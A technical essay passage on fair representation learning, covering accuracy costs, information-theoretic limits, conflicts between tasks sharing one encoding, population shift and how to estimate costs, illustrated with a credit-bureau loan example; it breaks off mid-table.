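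Mistakes in estimating people's group membership add to the error of a group-blind rule. Leaving a safety margin for sampling error also reduces accuracy, and the loss is greater the faster error falls as the permitted gap widens. Under equal opportunity, this rate never exceeds 1 for group-aware rules, but Hou and Zhang show that for group-blind rules it can grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the permitted gap. If the permitted gap is too small for the amount of data, any method that guarantees fairness will, on some distributions, have an excess error that doesn't shrink towards zero.

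They also tested a group-blind method on simulated data, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for calibration. When false negative rates could differ between groups by up to 8 percentage points, the best possible group-blind classifier has an error of 0.263, and their method averaged 0.312. With a 20-point limit, the figures were 0.217 and 0.253. An encoder that releases the method's decision adds no error in theory, but here its error would be roughly 4 to 5 percentage points above the best possible because the rule must be learned from data.

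### How much is left for the bank to decide

A bank with a two-valued code has four deterministic options: accept everyone, refuse everyone, follow the code or do the opposite. All four satisfy parity, and doing the opposite has an error of 0.625 in the running example, so the encoding prevents unequal treatment but not bad lending. This arrangement seems to differ little from having the bureau make the loan decisions itself.

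I think this objection is largely correct for a single known task.

The bureau has to know the scores to reach zero cost, and if it knows them, it could make the decision itself. One reason for separating the roles was that the bureau may have no record of who defaulted, and without that record it can't build these encoders on its own. Agarwal and Deshpande's slices return some discretion to the bank over how many loans to make and how to weigh its mistakes. But the slices keep only a person's approximate rank for one outcome, and may be useless for predicting another.

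Under demographic parity, the bureau can let the bank supply the scoring formula without having to trust it, because the encoder is fair whatever scores it uses. The bureau applies the formula to its records, draws the ranks and returns only the slices. A dishonest bank could still supply a formula that favours unqualified members of one group, which demographic parity never prevented, but it couldn't make acceptance rates differ between groups. This arrangement would not be safe under predictive equality, where wrong scores make the encoder unfair.

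A more basic objection is that one shouldn't require every possible classifier to be fair. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement forces the groups' distributions to be nearly identical, which they call absurd. They propose a weaker goal, which is to find an "ideal" distribution on which the most accurate classifier is exactly fair for every weighting of the two kinds of mistake. For one known task, though, identical distributions are less absurd than they sound, because the slices have exactly the same distribution in both groups and add no cost for any of those weightings.

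Under the weaker goal, the representation also no longer protects against a hostile user. For a single normally distributed feature, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if three things match across groups: the number of standard deviations between the means of good payers and defaulters, the ratio of their standard deviations, and the odds of repaying. Suppose good payers average 600 points and defaulters 500 in one group, and 400 and 300 in the other. All the standard deviations are 50, and half of each group would repay. A bank that minimises its errors uses a cutoff of 550 for the first group and 350 for the second, and accepts 84% of the good payers in each. A bank that wants to discriminate can use a cutoff of 450 for everyone, which accepts 92% of the first group and 8% of the second.

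## Measuring the loss in bits or squared error

A person's score affects the error rate only through which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose a code merges two equally large sets of applicants, one with a score of 0.55 and the other with a score of 0.95. A bank that only accepts or rejects applicants accepts everyone with or without the merger, and 25% of them default either way, so its accuracy doesn't change. But a bank that sets each borrower's interest rate by the risk of default loses information it needs, because it must now quote one rate to people whose risks are 45% and 5%.

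### Log loss and mutual information

To count that loss, let the user announce a probability q that Y = 1 instead of a decision. Log loss charges −log₂ q if Y turns out to be 1 and −log₂(1 − q) if it turns out to be 0. A forecast of 0.95 therefore costs 0.07 when the person repays and 4.3 when they default. For people with score p, the best forecast is p itself, and its average charge is the entropy

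h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. Its average over all codes, written H(Y|Z), is the lowest log loss that any user of Z can reach. The mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the number of bits by which the code reduces uncertainty about Y. In the merger above, the average entropy rises from 0.64 to 0.81 bits, so the code loses 0.17 bits of information about Y.

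Squared error charges (Y − q)² instead. The best forecast is again p, and its average charge is the variance p(1 − p).

Kozdoba and colleagues treat all such measures together, as concave functions of the score p. Their basic example is the error rate, min(p, 1 − p). A code's score is the average score of the people assigned to it, and a concave function of an average is never less than the average of the function. Encoding therefore never reduces uncertainty about Y, as long as the encoder has no information about Y beyond what X and S provide.

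Merging people with different scores into one code always raises entropy and variance, because both are curved everywhere as functions of the score. It raises the error rate only when some of the merged scores are above one half and others are below, because the error rate is made of two straight lines that meet at one half.

### The running example in bits

Here are the best attainable values in the loan example:

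| What the bank sees | Error | Log loss (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.25 | 0.656 | 0.156 |
| Coin-tossing encoder | 0.375 | 0.954 | 0.234 |
| Constant code | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Since H(Y) is 1 bit, the original records carry 0.344 bits about repayment. The coin-tossing encoder, which has no accuracy cost, carries only 0.046.

No representation that is exactly independent of S can carry more. Under independence, half the people with any given code come from group a, where every score is 0.75. The other half come from group b. If a share v of them have a long history, the code's score is

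½ · 0.75 + ½ · 0.5v = 0.375 + 0.25v.

Every code's score therefore lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and the average is one half. Because entropy is concave, average uncertainty is lowest when half the people have codes that score 3/8 and the other half have codes that score 5/8. The coin-tossing encoder achieves this. A fair forecaster with the full records faces the same limit, because forecasts that are distributed identically in both groups are a representation independent of S. The fairness requirement therefore accounts for the whole fall of about 0.30 bits, and the cost of fair representation is zero in bits as well.

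This reasoning also applies to Agarwal and Deshpande's slices, which match the top of one group with the top of the other and so spread the codes' scores as widely as exact parity allows. Under any concave measure, the slices therefore lose no more than exact parity requires. Releasing only a decision can lose more. In the earlier variant with slices scoring 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35, the three codes carry 0.070 bits. Merging the first two to make a two-valued code adds no errors but lowers this by 0.004 bits, to 0.066.

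The share of the total loss that comes from the cost of fair representation also depends on the measure. For the constant code, it is half of the loss in accuracy but only 13% of the loss in bits.

### Maximising information under a limit on leakage

Information theorists pose the design of a fair representation as an optimisation problem: choose the encoder that maximises I(Y;Z), subject to

I(S;Z) ≤ ε and I(X;Z) ≤ r.

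The first limit caps how much the code reveals about the group, and the second caps the total information it keeps about the records. The baseline is the best value attainable under both limits, and an encoder's loss is the number of bits by which it falls short of that baseline.

Even a small ε can allow a large gap in acceptance rates. The timid encoder, which relabels a quarter of group a, reveals 0.049 bits about S but lets a bank create a 25-point gap. With two groups of equal size, 0.1 bits allows a 37-point gap. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by information, limits the gap for such groups to about 1.18·√ε. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points from this bound, a regulator must set ε to about 0.0018 bits.

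Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, prove that no encoder can exceed

I(Y;Z) ≤ min{H(Y|S) + ε, H(Y|X) + r}.

The first half follows from the identity I(Y;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(Y;Z|S) − I(S;Z|Y). The first term on the right is at most ε, the second is at most H(Y|S), and the third is nonnegative, so subtracting it cannot raise the total. Replacing S with X gives the other half. The upper bound may not be attainable, as Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) stress when they reuse it in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*. In the running example, with exact parity and no limit on r, the bound is 0.81 bits, more than twice the information the original records carry about Y.

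The 2025 paper also constructs encoders that give lower bounds. The main tool is the functional representation lemma. It states that for any two variables, one can write the second as a function of the first and some extra variable that is independent of the first. (The random ranks behind the slices are an example: they are independent of the group, and group and rank together determine the score.) The construction builds such a variable for S and X, lets it reveal exactly ε bits about S, and replaces it with a blank at random if it would exceed the limit r. If r is at least H(X|S) + ε, the resulting code carries at least

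H(Y|S) − H(S|Y) + ε

bits about Y. When Y determines S, the middle term is zero and the code reaches the ceiling.

These encoders are allowed to use Y itself. In one of the paper's examples, Y is one of 1,000 equally likely symbols, X is a noisy copy that is correct a third of the time, and S depends on the symbol's last digit. With ε = 0.1 the ceiling is about 9.1 bits, and the construction reaches it once r is large enough. But X and S together carry only about 3.2 bits about Y, and the rest comes from the encoder's access to Y. Someone publishing historical data may have that access, but a credit bureau encoding new applicants does not yet know who will repay.

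### A limit on every code

An average such as I(S;Z) can also hide a rare but revealing code. With equal groups, a code carried by 5% of people, all of them in group a, adds up to a leak of only about 0.05 bits. In *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) therefore impose a limit on each code z separately:

Σ (P(s | z) − P(s))² / P(s) ≤ ε², summed over the groups s.

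(The paper's printed definition also squares the denominator, but its derivation uses this form.) With two equal groups, the share of group a among people with any given code must then stay within ε/2 of one half, and no user can create a gap larger than ε.

Here the encoder's only input is X. The paper also assumes that X has as many values as S and that the matrix of probabilities P(S|X) is invertible. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues had shown that exact parity leaves no information about Y under these conditions. The running example meets these conditions when the encoder cannot use S, so its group-blind encoder was useless under exact parity.

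For small ε, information is approximately quadratic in how far the codes shift the distributions. With two groups, the approximate problem has a closed-form solution:

I(Y;Z) ≈ ½ · ε² · (σ/K)².

The result is in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. σ is a singular value of a matrix built from P(Y|X) and the inverse of P(S|X), and it measures how strongly a permitted shift in the distribution of S moves the distribution of Y. K is 1 unless the limit r forces the encoder to shrink the shift. The optimal code takes two equally likely values, which shift the distribution of S equally far in opposite directions. Halving ε cuts the information to a quarter.

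In the paper's numerical example, σ is 3.2 and r does not bind. (One probability, printed as 1/4, should be 3/4.) At ε = 0.0125, about the largest value the theorem covers for these numbers, the formula gives 0.0012 bits, roughly a twelfth of the 0.0137 bits that X carries. The example continues up to ε = 0.05, where the formula gives 0.0185 bits, which no encoder can reach because it is more than X carries.

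### The attainable region

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot every possible encoder as a point whose coordinates are its information about Y and about S. The region these points fill is convex because a bureau can choose between two encoders at random and tell the user which one it used. This gives the average of the two points, weighted by the probabilities of choosing each encoder.

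For classification they assume that X determines both Y and S, and they find two corners exactly. An encoder that is independent of S can carry at most

H(Y) − Δ · H(S)

bits about Y, where Δ is the difference in base rates. The proof again gives people ranks, with the good payers in each group at the top. At ranks between the two base rates, everyone in one group repays and everyone in the other defaults, so without the group the user cannot tell which will happen. At the other corner, an encoder that keeps all information about Y must reveal at least I(S;Y) bits about the group, and releasing Y itself reveals no more than that. Convexity makes every point on the line between the corners attainable, but better encoders may exist beyond the line. The description is therefore only partial.

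If the loan records revealed exactly who would repay, the first corner would be at 1 − ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits. The actual records are noisy, and the limit is 0.046. Zhao and colleagues remark that Δ · H(S) remains an additional loss when X does not determine Y. The running example contradicts this, since adding 0.5 to the original log loss of 0.656 gives more than the 1 bit that a constant code achieves. Noise also undermines their test for suboptimal encoders, which flags any encoder for which

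I(S;Z)/I(S;Y) + H(Y|Z)/(Δ · H(S)) > 1.

For the coin-tossing encoder the left side is 1.9, although no exactly fair encoder carries more information.

For regression, where Y and S are numbers, the coordinates are the shares of their variance that Z explains. Suppose that X determines both, that ρ is their correlation, and that Z may explain at most a share α of the variance of S, with α no larger than ρ². The share of the variance of Y that Z explains is then at most

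(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + |ρ| · √α)².

(This is a shorter form of their formula.) If the features are normally distributed, the bound is exact and a single weighted sum of the features reaches it. With a correlation of 0.5, an encoder that explains none of the variance of S can explain up to 75% of the variance of Y. Allowing it to explain a little of the variance of S can raise that limit substantially, to 83% if it may explain 1% and to 91% if it may explain 5%.

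Zhao and colleagues also give noisy versions, which are valid bounds but not always attainable. In the loan example, the bound on explained variance under exact parity is 0.031, but the best fair encoder reaches 0.016. Their fairness condition is weaker than independence because it requires only that the average of S be the same for every code. For two groups this is equivalent to independence, but if S is age, the codes could still separate people in their forties from a mixture of the young and the old.

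### A closed-form encoder

These results describe what is possible but mostly don't provide an encoder for real data. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive one without iterative training. Each coordinate of their code is a weighted sum of a person's similarities to the people in the training data, as measured by a kernel function. The weights maximise

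(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, S),

where Dep(Z, S) adds up the squared covariances between the coordinates of Z and a complete set of functions of S, and λ sets the weight on fairness. The coordinates must also be nearly uncorrelated with one another, so that the code doesn't repeat itself.

The solution comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem, a standard matrix calculation. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate, and its eigenvalue is that coordinate's contribution to the objective. The best code keeps the coordinates with non-negative eigenvalues, so the calculation also determines how many numbers the code contains.

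Dep can miss some kinds of dependence because it transforms S but not Z. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that it still detects every kind if Z and the transformed S are approximately jointly normal, which they consider plausible when Z is a low-dimensional projection of high-dimensional data. If normality fails, Dep detects only differences in the average of Z. Suppose the code is always 0 in group a and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in group b. Both averages are 0, so Dep(Z, S) is zero, but a hostile bank can identify everyone's group from the code. A regulator therefore still has to measure the total variation distance.

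Sadeghi and colleagues also prove that a linear predictor on their code can match the best possible squared-error predictor on the original data. The theorem covers only λ = 0, where there is no fairness requirement, so it doesn't rule out higher error when the code has to be fair.

### Which measure suits which user

A bank that makes one fixed yes-or-no decision should measure the cost in errors, weighted if one kind of mistake is worse, because a code that carries more bits can still lead to more errors. Suppose one code divides people into halves with scores of 0.65 and 0.35, while another gives 10% of people a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.44. The second carries more information (0.108 bits against 0.066), but its lowest possible error rate is 40%, compared with 35% for the first.

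Log loss suits a user who needs probabilities, such as a lender pricing risk or a bank that hasn't yet chosen its threshold. It is very high for confident mistakes, and a single forecast of zero probability for an event that happens makes it infinite. Squared error on a yes-or-no outcome also rewards accurate probabilities, but it never exceeds 1 per prediction, so it is easier to estimate from a small sample. For numerical predictions, such as the amount a borrower will fail to repay, squared error is appropriate if large errors matter disproportionately. Kozdoba and colleagues' method for computing the fairness-accuracy frontier works with any concave measure, so a user who needs probabilities can replace the error rate with log loss and keep the same limit on total variation distance.

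## Using one representation for several or unknown tasks

Every cost-free encoder described so far serves one outcome, such as repayment. But fair representations were originally meant, in part, to let many users share one encoding. A credit bureau, for example, may want to sell the same codes to lenders, landlords and employers. A lemma of Kozdoba and colleagues indicates why this is hard. For a single target, the best encoder needs only each person's group and their score for that target. It can give the same code to two people who are equally likely to repay, even if one is far more likely to stay in a job, and an employer can't recover that difference from the code. The bureau could try to keep more information, but parity sometimes makes this impossible.

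### Two tasks that cannot share an encoding

Suppose a bank wants to know who would repay a loan, and an employer wants to know who would stay for a year. Groups a and b are the same size. Each contains two equally common types of people, and a person's type determines both outcomes.

| Type | Group | Would repay (task 1) | Would stay (task 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a | yes | no |
| a2 | a | no | yes |
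| b1 | b | yes | yes |
| b2 | b | no | no |

Half of each group would repay and half of each group would stay. With the full records, the bank and the employer could each make perfect decisions that satisfy demographic parity, so the price of fairness is zero for both tasks. A bureau that served only one of them could release the perfect decision without any loss of accuracy. But if both receive the same exactly fair representation, their error rates add up to at least 0.5.

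To prove this, take any representation that is independent of the group, randomised or not, and consider the people who share one code. Half of them come from each group. Let s be the share of a1 among those from group a, and t the share of b1 among those from group b. Then

share who would repay = (s + t)/2,

share who would stay = (1 − s + t)/2.

The best a user can do is to treat everyone with this code as the majority deserves, so the two error rates are

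e₁ = min((s + t)/2, 1 − (s + t)/2),

e₂ = min((1 − s + t)/2, (1 + s − t)/2).

Both e₁ and e₂ are the smaller of two linear expressions, so their sum is concave in s and t. A concave function on a square reaches its minimum at a corner. If s and t are both 0 or both 1, then e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1/2. If one is 0 and the other is 1, then e₁ = 1/2 and e₂ = 0. The sum is 1/2 at all four corners, so it is at least 1/2 for every code and therefore also on average.

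An encoder that adds no error for the bank must have e₁ = 0 for every code, so s and t must be both 0 or both 1. The employer's error is then 1/2 for every code, which is no better than guessing.

| Encoding | Bank's error | Employer's error |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {a2, b1} and {a1, b2} | 0.5 | 0 |
| b1 and b2 separate, group a assigned by coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same code for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

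With the coin toss, both users have the same error, and all of it falls on group a: they judge half of that group wrongly and everyone in group b correctly. No exactly fair encoder can bring both users' errors below 0.25, so a bureau that doesn't know which of the two tasks its codes will serve must risk an error of at least that much. Better training or a more faithful reconstruction of the records can't lower this bound.

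The conflict arises because the two perfect decisions together reveal the group. Anyone who would do exactly one of the two things is in group a, and anyone who would do both or neither is in group b. If each combination of answers, not just each answer separately, were equally common in both groups, the bureau could release both decisions and no one would lose anything.

A looser limit helps only in proportion. Let d be the total variation distance between the two groups' codes. The same check of the corners, with each code weighted by how common it is in each group, gives

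e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ Σ min(P(z | a), P(z | b)) = ½ (1 − d).

The bureau can reach this bound by releasing a person's true type with probability d and a fair code otherwise. A regulator who permits a 20-point gap therefore lowers the combined error from 0.5 to 0.4. Full accuracy for both users requires d = 1, which lets a hostile user accept all of one group and none of the other.

### When the population changes

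Reusing a representation can break its fairness guarantee even when accuracy doesn't matter. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that no non-constant representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. Given any classifier that accepts some people and refuses others, they construct a population split evenly between two groups, in which the classifier accepts everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other.

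These results assume deterministic encoders, but coin tosses don't remove the problem. In the loan example, the coin-tossing encoder gives the code "long" to half of group a, which is fair only because half of group b has a long history. If 80% of group b has a long history at another branch of the bank, accepting applicants with the code "long" there means accepting 80% of group b and 50% of group a.

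Lechner and colleagues also give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a local branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. This change in relative size doesn't by itself violate demographic parity, which compares rates within groups, as long as each group's own mix of records stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan call this kind of change subpopulation shift. The slices that Agarwal and Deshpande construct for a single task remain free of cost under it, though the best end point may change.

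The damage from a change within the groups has a simple limit. Suppose the mix of records in group a moves by a total variation distance of τ_a, and the mix in group b by τ_b. No rule's acceptance rate in a group can change by more than that group's distance. An encoder that limited the gap to ε on the old population therefore limits it to

ε + τ_a + τ_b

on the new one. In the branch example, ε and τ_a are 0 and τ_b is 0.3, so the 30-point gap is exactly as large as the limit allows. The theorem of Lechner and colleagues concerns arbitrary changes, and their description of general-purpose fair representations as "basically a futile effort" seems too strong for a regulator who expects small ones. Still, the regulator has to check. For demographic parity, this requires only the records and group labels of the new applicants.

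Equalized odds is sometimes the more robust criterion. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies what happens when an outcome becomes more or less common within each group, but the people with a given outcome otherwise look the same as before. It proves that some fairness criteria still hold exactly in the new population, while others can drift even if the classifier stays fixed. In the loan example, suppose the share of group b who would repay rises from 25% to 50%, while good payers and defaulters are each as likely as before to have a long history. The share of group b with a long history rises from one half to two thirds, so the coin-tossing encoder now permits a gap of 17 points. The encoder built for predictive equality is unaffected, because it gives its better code to a third of each group's defaulters, however many there are.

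Most positive results avoid the problem by assuming a fixed population that the designer can sample. Lechner and colleagues point this out and accept that demographic parity is achievable under that assumption, but they doubt that the assumption often holds, since applicants differ between universities, bank branches, loan sizes and years. The high-confidence guarantee of Luo and colleagues also assumes a fixed population. It still holds if people with the same records start to behave differently, because it doesn't use the outcomes, but they leave changes in the features or in group membership to future work.

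### Equalized odds for two tasks

Even when the population is fixed and known, a representation that guarantees equalized odds for one task may not guarantee it for another, because the labels differ. In the bank and employer example, the encoding that groups a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 satisfies equalized odds perfectly for repayment. But an employer who uses it to hire everyone in {a1, b1} rejects every good candidate in group a and accepts every good candidate in group b.

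The main theorem of Lechner and colleagues concerns two tasks on the same population, where the records determine both labels and at least one task has unequal base rates. No representation can then do all of the following:

- guarantee equalized odds for task 1, whatever classifier the user chooses;
- guarantee equalized odds for task 2 in the same sense;
- allow perfect prediction of both labels.

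If both labels are perfectly predictable from Z, a user working on task 1 could base decisions on the label for task 2. Equalized odds for task 1 then requires the share of people who would stay to be the same in both groups, both among those who would repay and among those who would default. Swapping the tasks gives two more conditions. Together, the four conditions imply that each combination of labels is equally common in both groups, so the base rates must be equal too.

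There are trivial exceptions when the two tasks have the same labels or exactly opposite labels, though the printed proof overlooks the case of opposite labels. The theorem doesn't cover the bank and employer, whose base rates are equal, but its reasoning still applies because the combinations of labels differ between the groups.

The theorem rules out perfect accuracy but doesn't show how much accuracy must be lost. Lechner and colleagues suggest quantifying this trade-off in further research. No one can predict perfectly from noisy data like the loan records anyway, so for such data the theorem gives little information about how much accuracy is lost.

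### Three kinds of user

How severe these results are depends on whom the bureau wants to guard against. Lechner and colleagues call the adversarial and indifferent users described earlier malicious and accuracy-driven, and they add a third kind, the fairness-driven user:

| User | Aim | What the representation must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | discriminate against a group | every classifier on Z is fair |
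| Accuracy-driven | make as few errors as possible | every most accurate classifier on Z is fair |
| Fairness-driven | be fair and reasonably accurate | at least one classifier on Z is fair enough and accurate enough |

If the bank and the employer were accuracy-driven, they could receive the unencoded records, because each would use its perfect classifier, which satisfies parity. The combined cost of 0.5 therefore comes entirely from guarding against a malicious user.

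But the weaker guarantee covers only tasks named in advance. Suppose a third user, with no intent to discriminate, wants to predict something that is true of everyone in group a and everyone of type b1. The most accurate classifier on the full records accepts all of group a and half of group b, which violates demographic parity. Of the three guarantees, only protection against malicious users ensures demographic parity for tasks nobody anticipated.

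When labels are perfectly predictable, an accuracy-driven user satisfies equalized odds on every task, because a classifier that makes no errors has equal error rates across groups. This fails when labels are noisy, as the Bayes classifier in the loan example shows. Lechner and colleagues add that a user who has only a labelled sample may not find the most accurate classifier, so the guarantee for accuracy-driven users may not hold in practice.

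The type of user also determines whether it is safe to add a feature to the representation. An extra feature can only help a fairness-driven user, but it can only give a malicious user more ways to discriminate. With an accuracy-driven user, it can increase or reduce unfairness. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the most accurate classifier wrongly accepts one person in each group. A new feature allows it to correct the mistake in only one group, so accuracy improves but the error rates become unequal. The same feature can reduce unfairness when the other features are different, so a regulator can't approve features one at a time.

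### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, look for a guarantee that doesn't require the bureau to know the task. They describe a representation by two numbers:

- α is the total variation distance between the codes of the two groups. Smaller means fairer.
- β is one minus the total variation distance between the codes of people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. Smaller means that the codes separate the two outcomes better.

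The guarantee covers seven measures of unfairness: the gaps in acceptance rates, in the two error rates and in the average of those two, plus three measures of whether scores mean the same thing in both groups. Each of the seven is at most

C · max(α, β),

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the group sizes. The bureau controls α without knowing the task, while β depends on what the user tries to predict. The guarantee is therefore good for any task that the codes happen to predict well.

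If α and β are both zero, the codes of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 don't overlap. The codes of the two groups have the same distribution overall, so they also have the same distribution within each outcome, and the groups' error rates must match. For other values, Shen and colleagues find the worst case with a linear program. They show that eight possible codes are enough for the error-rate gaps, so the program has 32 variables. The resulting limits are tight, meaning that some representation with the given α and β is that unfair.

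Shen and colleagues accept that decisions can be unfair on tasks that the codes predict badly, but argue that nobody is likely to deploy such inaccurate predictions. This is reasonable if the user wants accuracy, but it doesn't rule out harm by a malicious user. In the bank and employer example, the encoding that suits the bank has α = 0, but β = 1 for the employer's task. An employer who hires by that code gains no accuracy and creates a 100-point gap among good candidates.

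When base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero. After simplification, the trade-off that Shen and colleagues prove is

β ≥ P(S = 0) · P(S = 1) · Δ · (Δ − α) / (P(Y = 0) · P(Y = 1)),

where Δ is the difference in base rates. In the loan example this gives β ≥ 0.25 at exact parity. Zhao and Gordon's bound on the groups' errors implies β ≥ 0.5 there, so the formula is a valid limit but not the strongest one.

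Shen and colleagues learn such codes by training an encoder on a general-purpose objective, such as reconstructing the records, and penalising differences between the groups' codes. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct decisions in the two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares encoders trained with and without the penalty. For the face data, the last column shows how often the encoder ranks the right photograph first among thousands.

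| Data and sensitive attribute | Sensitive attribute predicted | Target predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census, gender | 84.6% → 57.3% | income: 81.1% → 68.1% |
| Photographs of objects, colour | 93.5% → 50.7% | shape: 80.4% → 84.6% |
| | | size: 80.5% → 86.8% |
| | | background: 98.6% → 96.1% |
| Faces, gender | 97.3% → 75.7% | identity: 49.9% → 34.3% |

The attributes of the objects are independent, so every combination is equally common for both colours. As in the two-task example, the tasks therefore do not conflict, and the penalty reduces accuracy very little. When Shen and colleagues made shape correlate with colour, accuracy fell for shape but hardly changed for size and background. In the census data, the base rates of men and women differ by 19.5 points, and income predictions became 13 points less accurate. These losses are relative to an unfair encoding, so they include the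 accuracy lost to fairness itself.

The guarantees are much weaker than the measured results. On the census data, the gap in acceptance rates was 3 percentage points, against a guaranteed limit of about 15. For equal opportunity, the gap was 4 points, but the guaranteed limit was 100, the largest gap possible. For the face encoder, the measured result depended heavily on which classifier the attacker used. A logistic regression recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of only 52.6%, but a support vector machine reached 75.7%, enough for a hostile user to create a gap of 51 points.

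### Transfer experiments

Madras and colleagues ran the first detailed test of reuse in 2018. They used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. The original task was to predict a measure of a patient's risk of death, and the new tasks were to predict insurance claims in ten categories. They trained an encoder, froze it, and trained a classifier for each new task without a fairness constraint.

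Their encoder gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks. On average, the sum of the gaps in the two error rates was about 20% lower than for a classifier trained directly on the records, though accuracy was slightly lower than for the other transferred models. The improvement varied widely: the sum fell from 0.181 to 0.051 in one category, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 in another, which is still very unfair. The encoder had to reconstruct the records during training, because otherwise the adversary would have removed everything unrelated to the original label. A network trained to make fair predictions on the original task was, on average, about as unfair on the new tasks as one trained with no fairness term.

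*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also warns that fine-tuning a fair model on a new task can make it unexpectedly unfair. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) calls for researchers to routinely test encoders on several tasks. It finds that training terms that don't refer to any task help encoders transfer to new tasks, but leaves open whether encoders trained this way can match one trained for a specific task.

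Experiments by Luo and colleagues in 2025 suggest that training a representation on one task's labels can make it less accurate on another task. They used the same health data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and reused the codes to predict age. Most of the methods that had trained on the original task's labels had the lowest accuracy on the new task. Several methods also broke the fairness limit more often than on the original task, but Luo and colleagues' own encoder stayed within it in at least 90% of runs. Giving their encoder the original task's labels improved its accuracy on that task only slightly, perhaps because a more predictive encoding also reveals more about the sensitive attribute and so fails the fairness test.

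*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* instead trains a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from many tables in advance and then predicts outcomes in a new table from labelled examples, without further training. The examples also include the sensitive attribute, and the network has learned to suppress information about whichever sensitive attribute they include. Across 120 tasks from US census surveys, the different versions reduced unfairness by 32–75% and accuracy by 2–11% relative to the strongest ordinary tabular foundation model. Results on 12 tasks from other datasets followed the same pattern. The accuracy loss again includes the loss due to fairness itself. In a test on income data from Alabama, the strictest version lowered the score for predicting the sensitive attribute from 0.783 to 0.542, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

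This doesn't avoid the two-task bound, because the model produces a different encoding for each set of labelled examples. If the bank runs the model itself, it can use the original records instead. If the bureau runs it, the model makes a new encoder for each task with little effort.

### Choosing what to release

Using a separate encoder for each task avoids the conflict, as long as the bureau can estimate the scores for each task and users can't combine their codes. The bank and the employer can each receive a perfect decision, but if they match their records, they can identify everyone's group. The bureau would need separate identifiers for each recipient, a contract against sharing, or a test of how well all the released codes together predict the group.

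A declared set of tasks suits a bureau whose users might pool their data. The bureau has to decide how much weight to give each task, since the loss may fall on one user or be spread across several. In principle, the theory of Kozdoba and colleagues can handle this case, because it allows any target with finitely many values and any concave measure of loss. The bureau can therefore treat each combination of labels as one value of the target and minimise a weighted average of the tasks' errors. However, their experiments cover only two-valued targets, and the amount of computation grows quickly as tasks are added.

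Other methods for declared tasks give a weaker guarantee. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) requires each component of a shared representation to satisfy demographic parity on each task. The perfect decisions for the bank and the employer each meet this requirement, but together they reveal the group. *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) gives a closed-form expression for the best predictions under demographic parity across several tasks. Before releasing such predictions together, a bureau should measure the distance between the groups' joint distributions of those predictions.

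When the tasks are unknown, the remaining option is a looser fairness limit. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate and fair prediction requires, rather than trying to remove all of it. For unknown tasks, nobody knows how much that is. In the bank and employer example, each additional point of permitted gap raises combined accuracy by only half a point, so a regulator who can restrict who receives the codes will usually do better with separate encoders.

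## Estimating the cost on real data

For the 800 loan applicants, a table of probabilities is enough to calculate the cost. A bureau with real records has only a sample, so it must estimate the lowest error anyone can reach on Z and the lowest error a fair classifier could reach on the original records. It must also find out how unfair the worst user of Z could be, because that determines which fair classifiers belong in the comparison. For demographic parity, the procedure has four steps:

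1. Measure the largest gap in acceptance rates that a hostile user could create from Z. Call it d.
2. Estimate the fairness-accuracy frontier on the original records and read off E(d), the lowest error at a permitted gap of d.
3. Train strong classifiers to predict Y from Z and take the lowest error.
4. Subtract E(d) from that error, with error bars that cover all three estimates.

### Checking what the encoding leaks

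To measure d, the bureau trains an adversary to predict S from Z. The gap this adversary creates is only a lower bound on d, since a better adversary might create a larger one.

If the adversary is weak, a leaking encoder can look fairer and less costly than it is. In the loan example, E(d) is 0.375 − 0.25d for gaps of up to 50 points. Suppose that the best classifier on some encoder's codes has an error of 0.30, and that the worst user can create a 50-point gap. The best classifier allowed a 50-point gap has an error of E(0.5) = 0.25, so the encoder's cost is 0.05. If the bureau's adversary finds a gap of only 25 points, the bureau compares 0.30 with E(0.25) = 0.3125 and estimates the cost at −0.0125. The bureau can tell that a negative estimate is wrong, but if the error on the codes were slightly higher, the estimate would be small and positive, and nobody would notice the mistake.

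Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev show in *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) how large this effect can be on the Adult census data. They attacked three encoders, each trained against an adversary, and compared them with their own method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Predicting income | Predicting S, adversary from the training family | Predicting S, other adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
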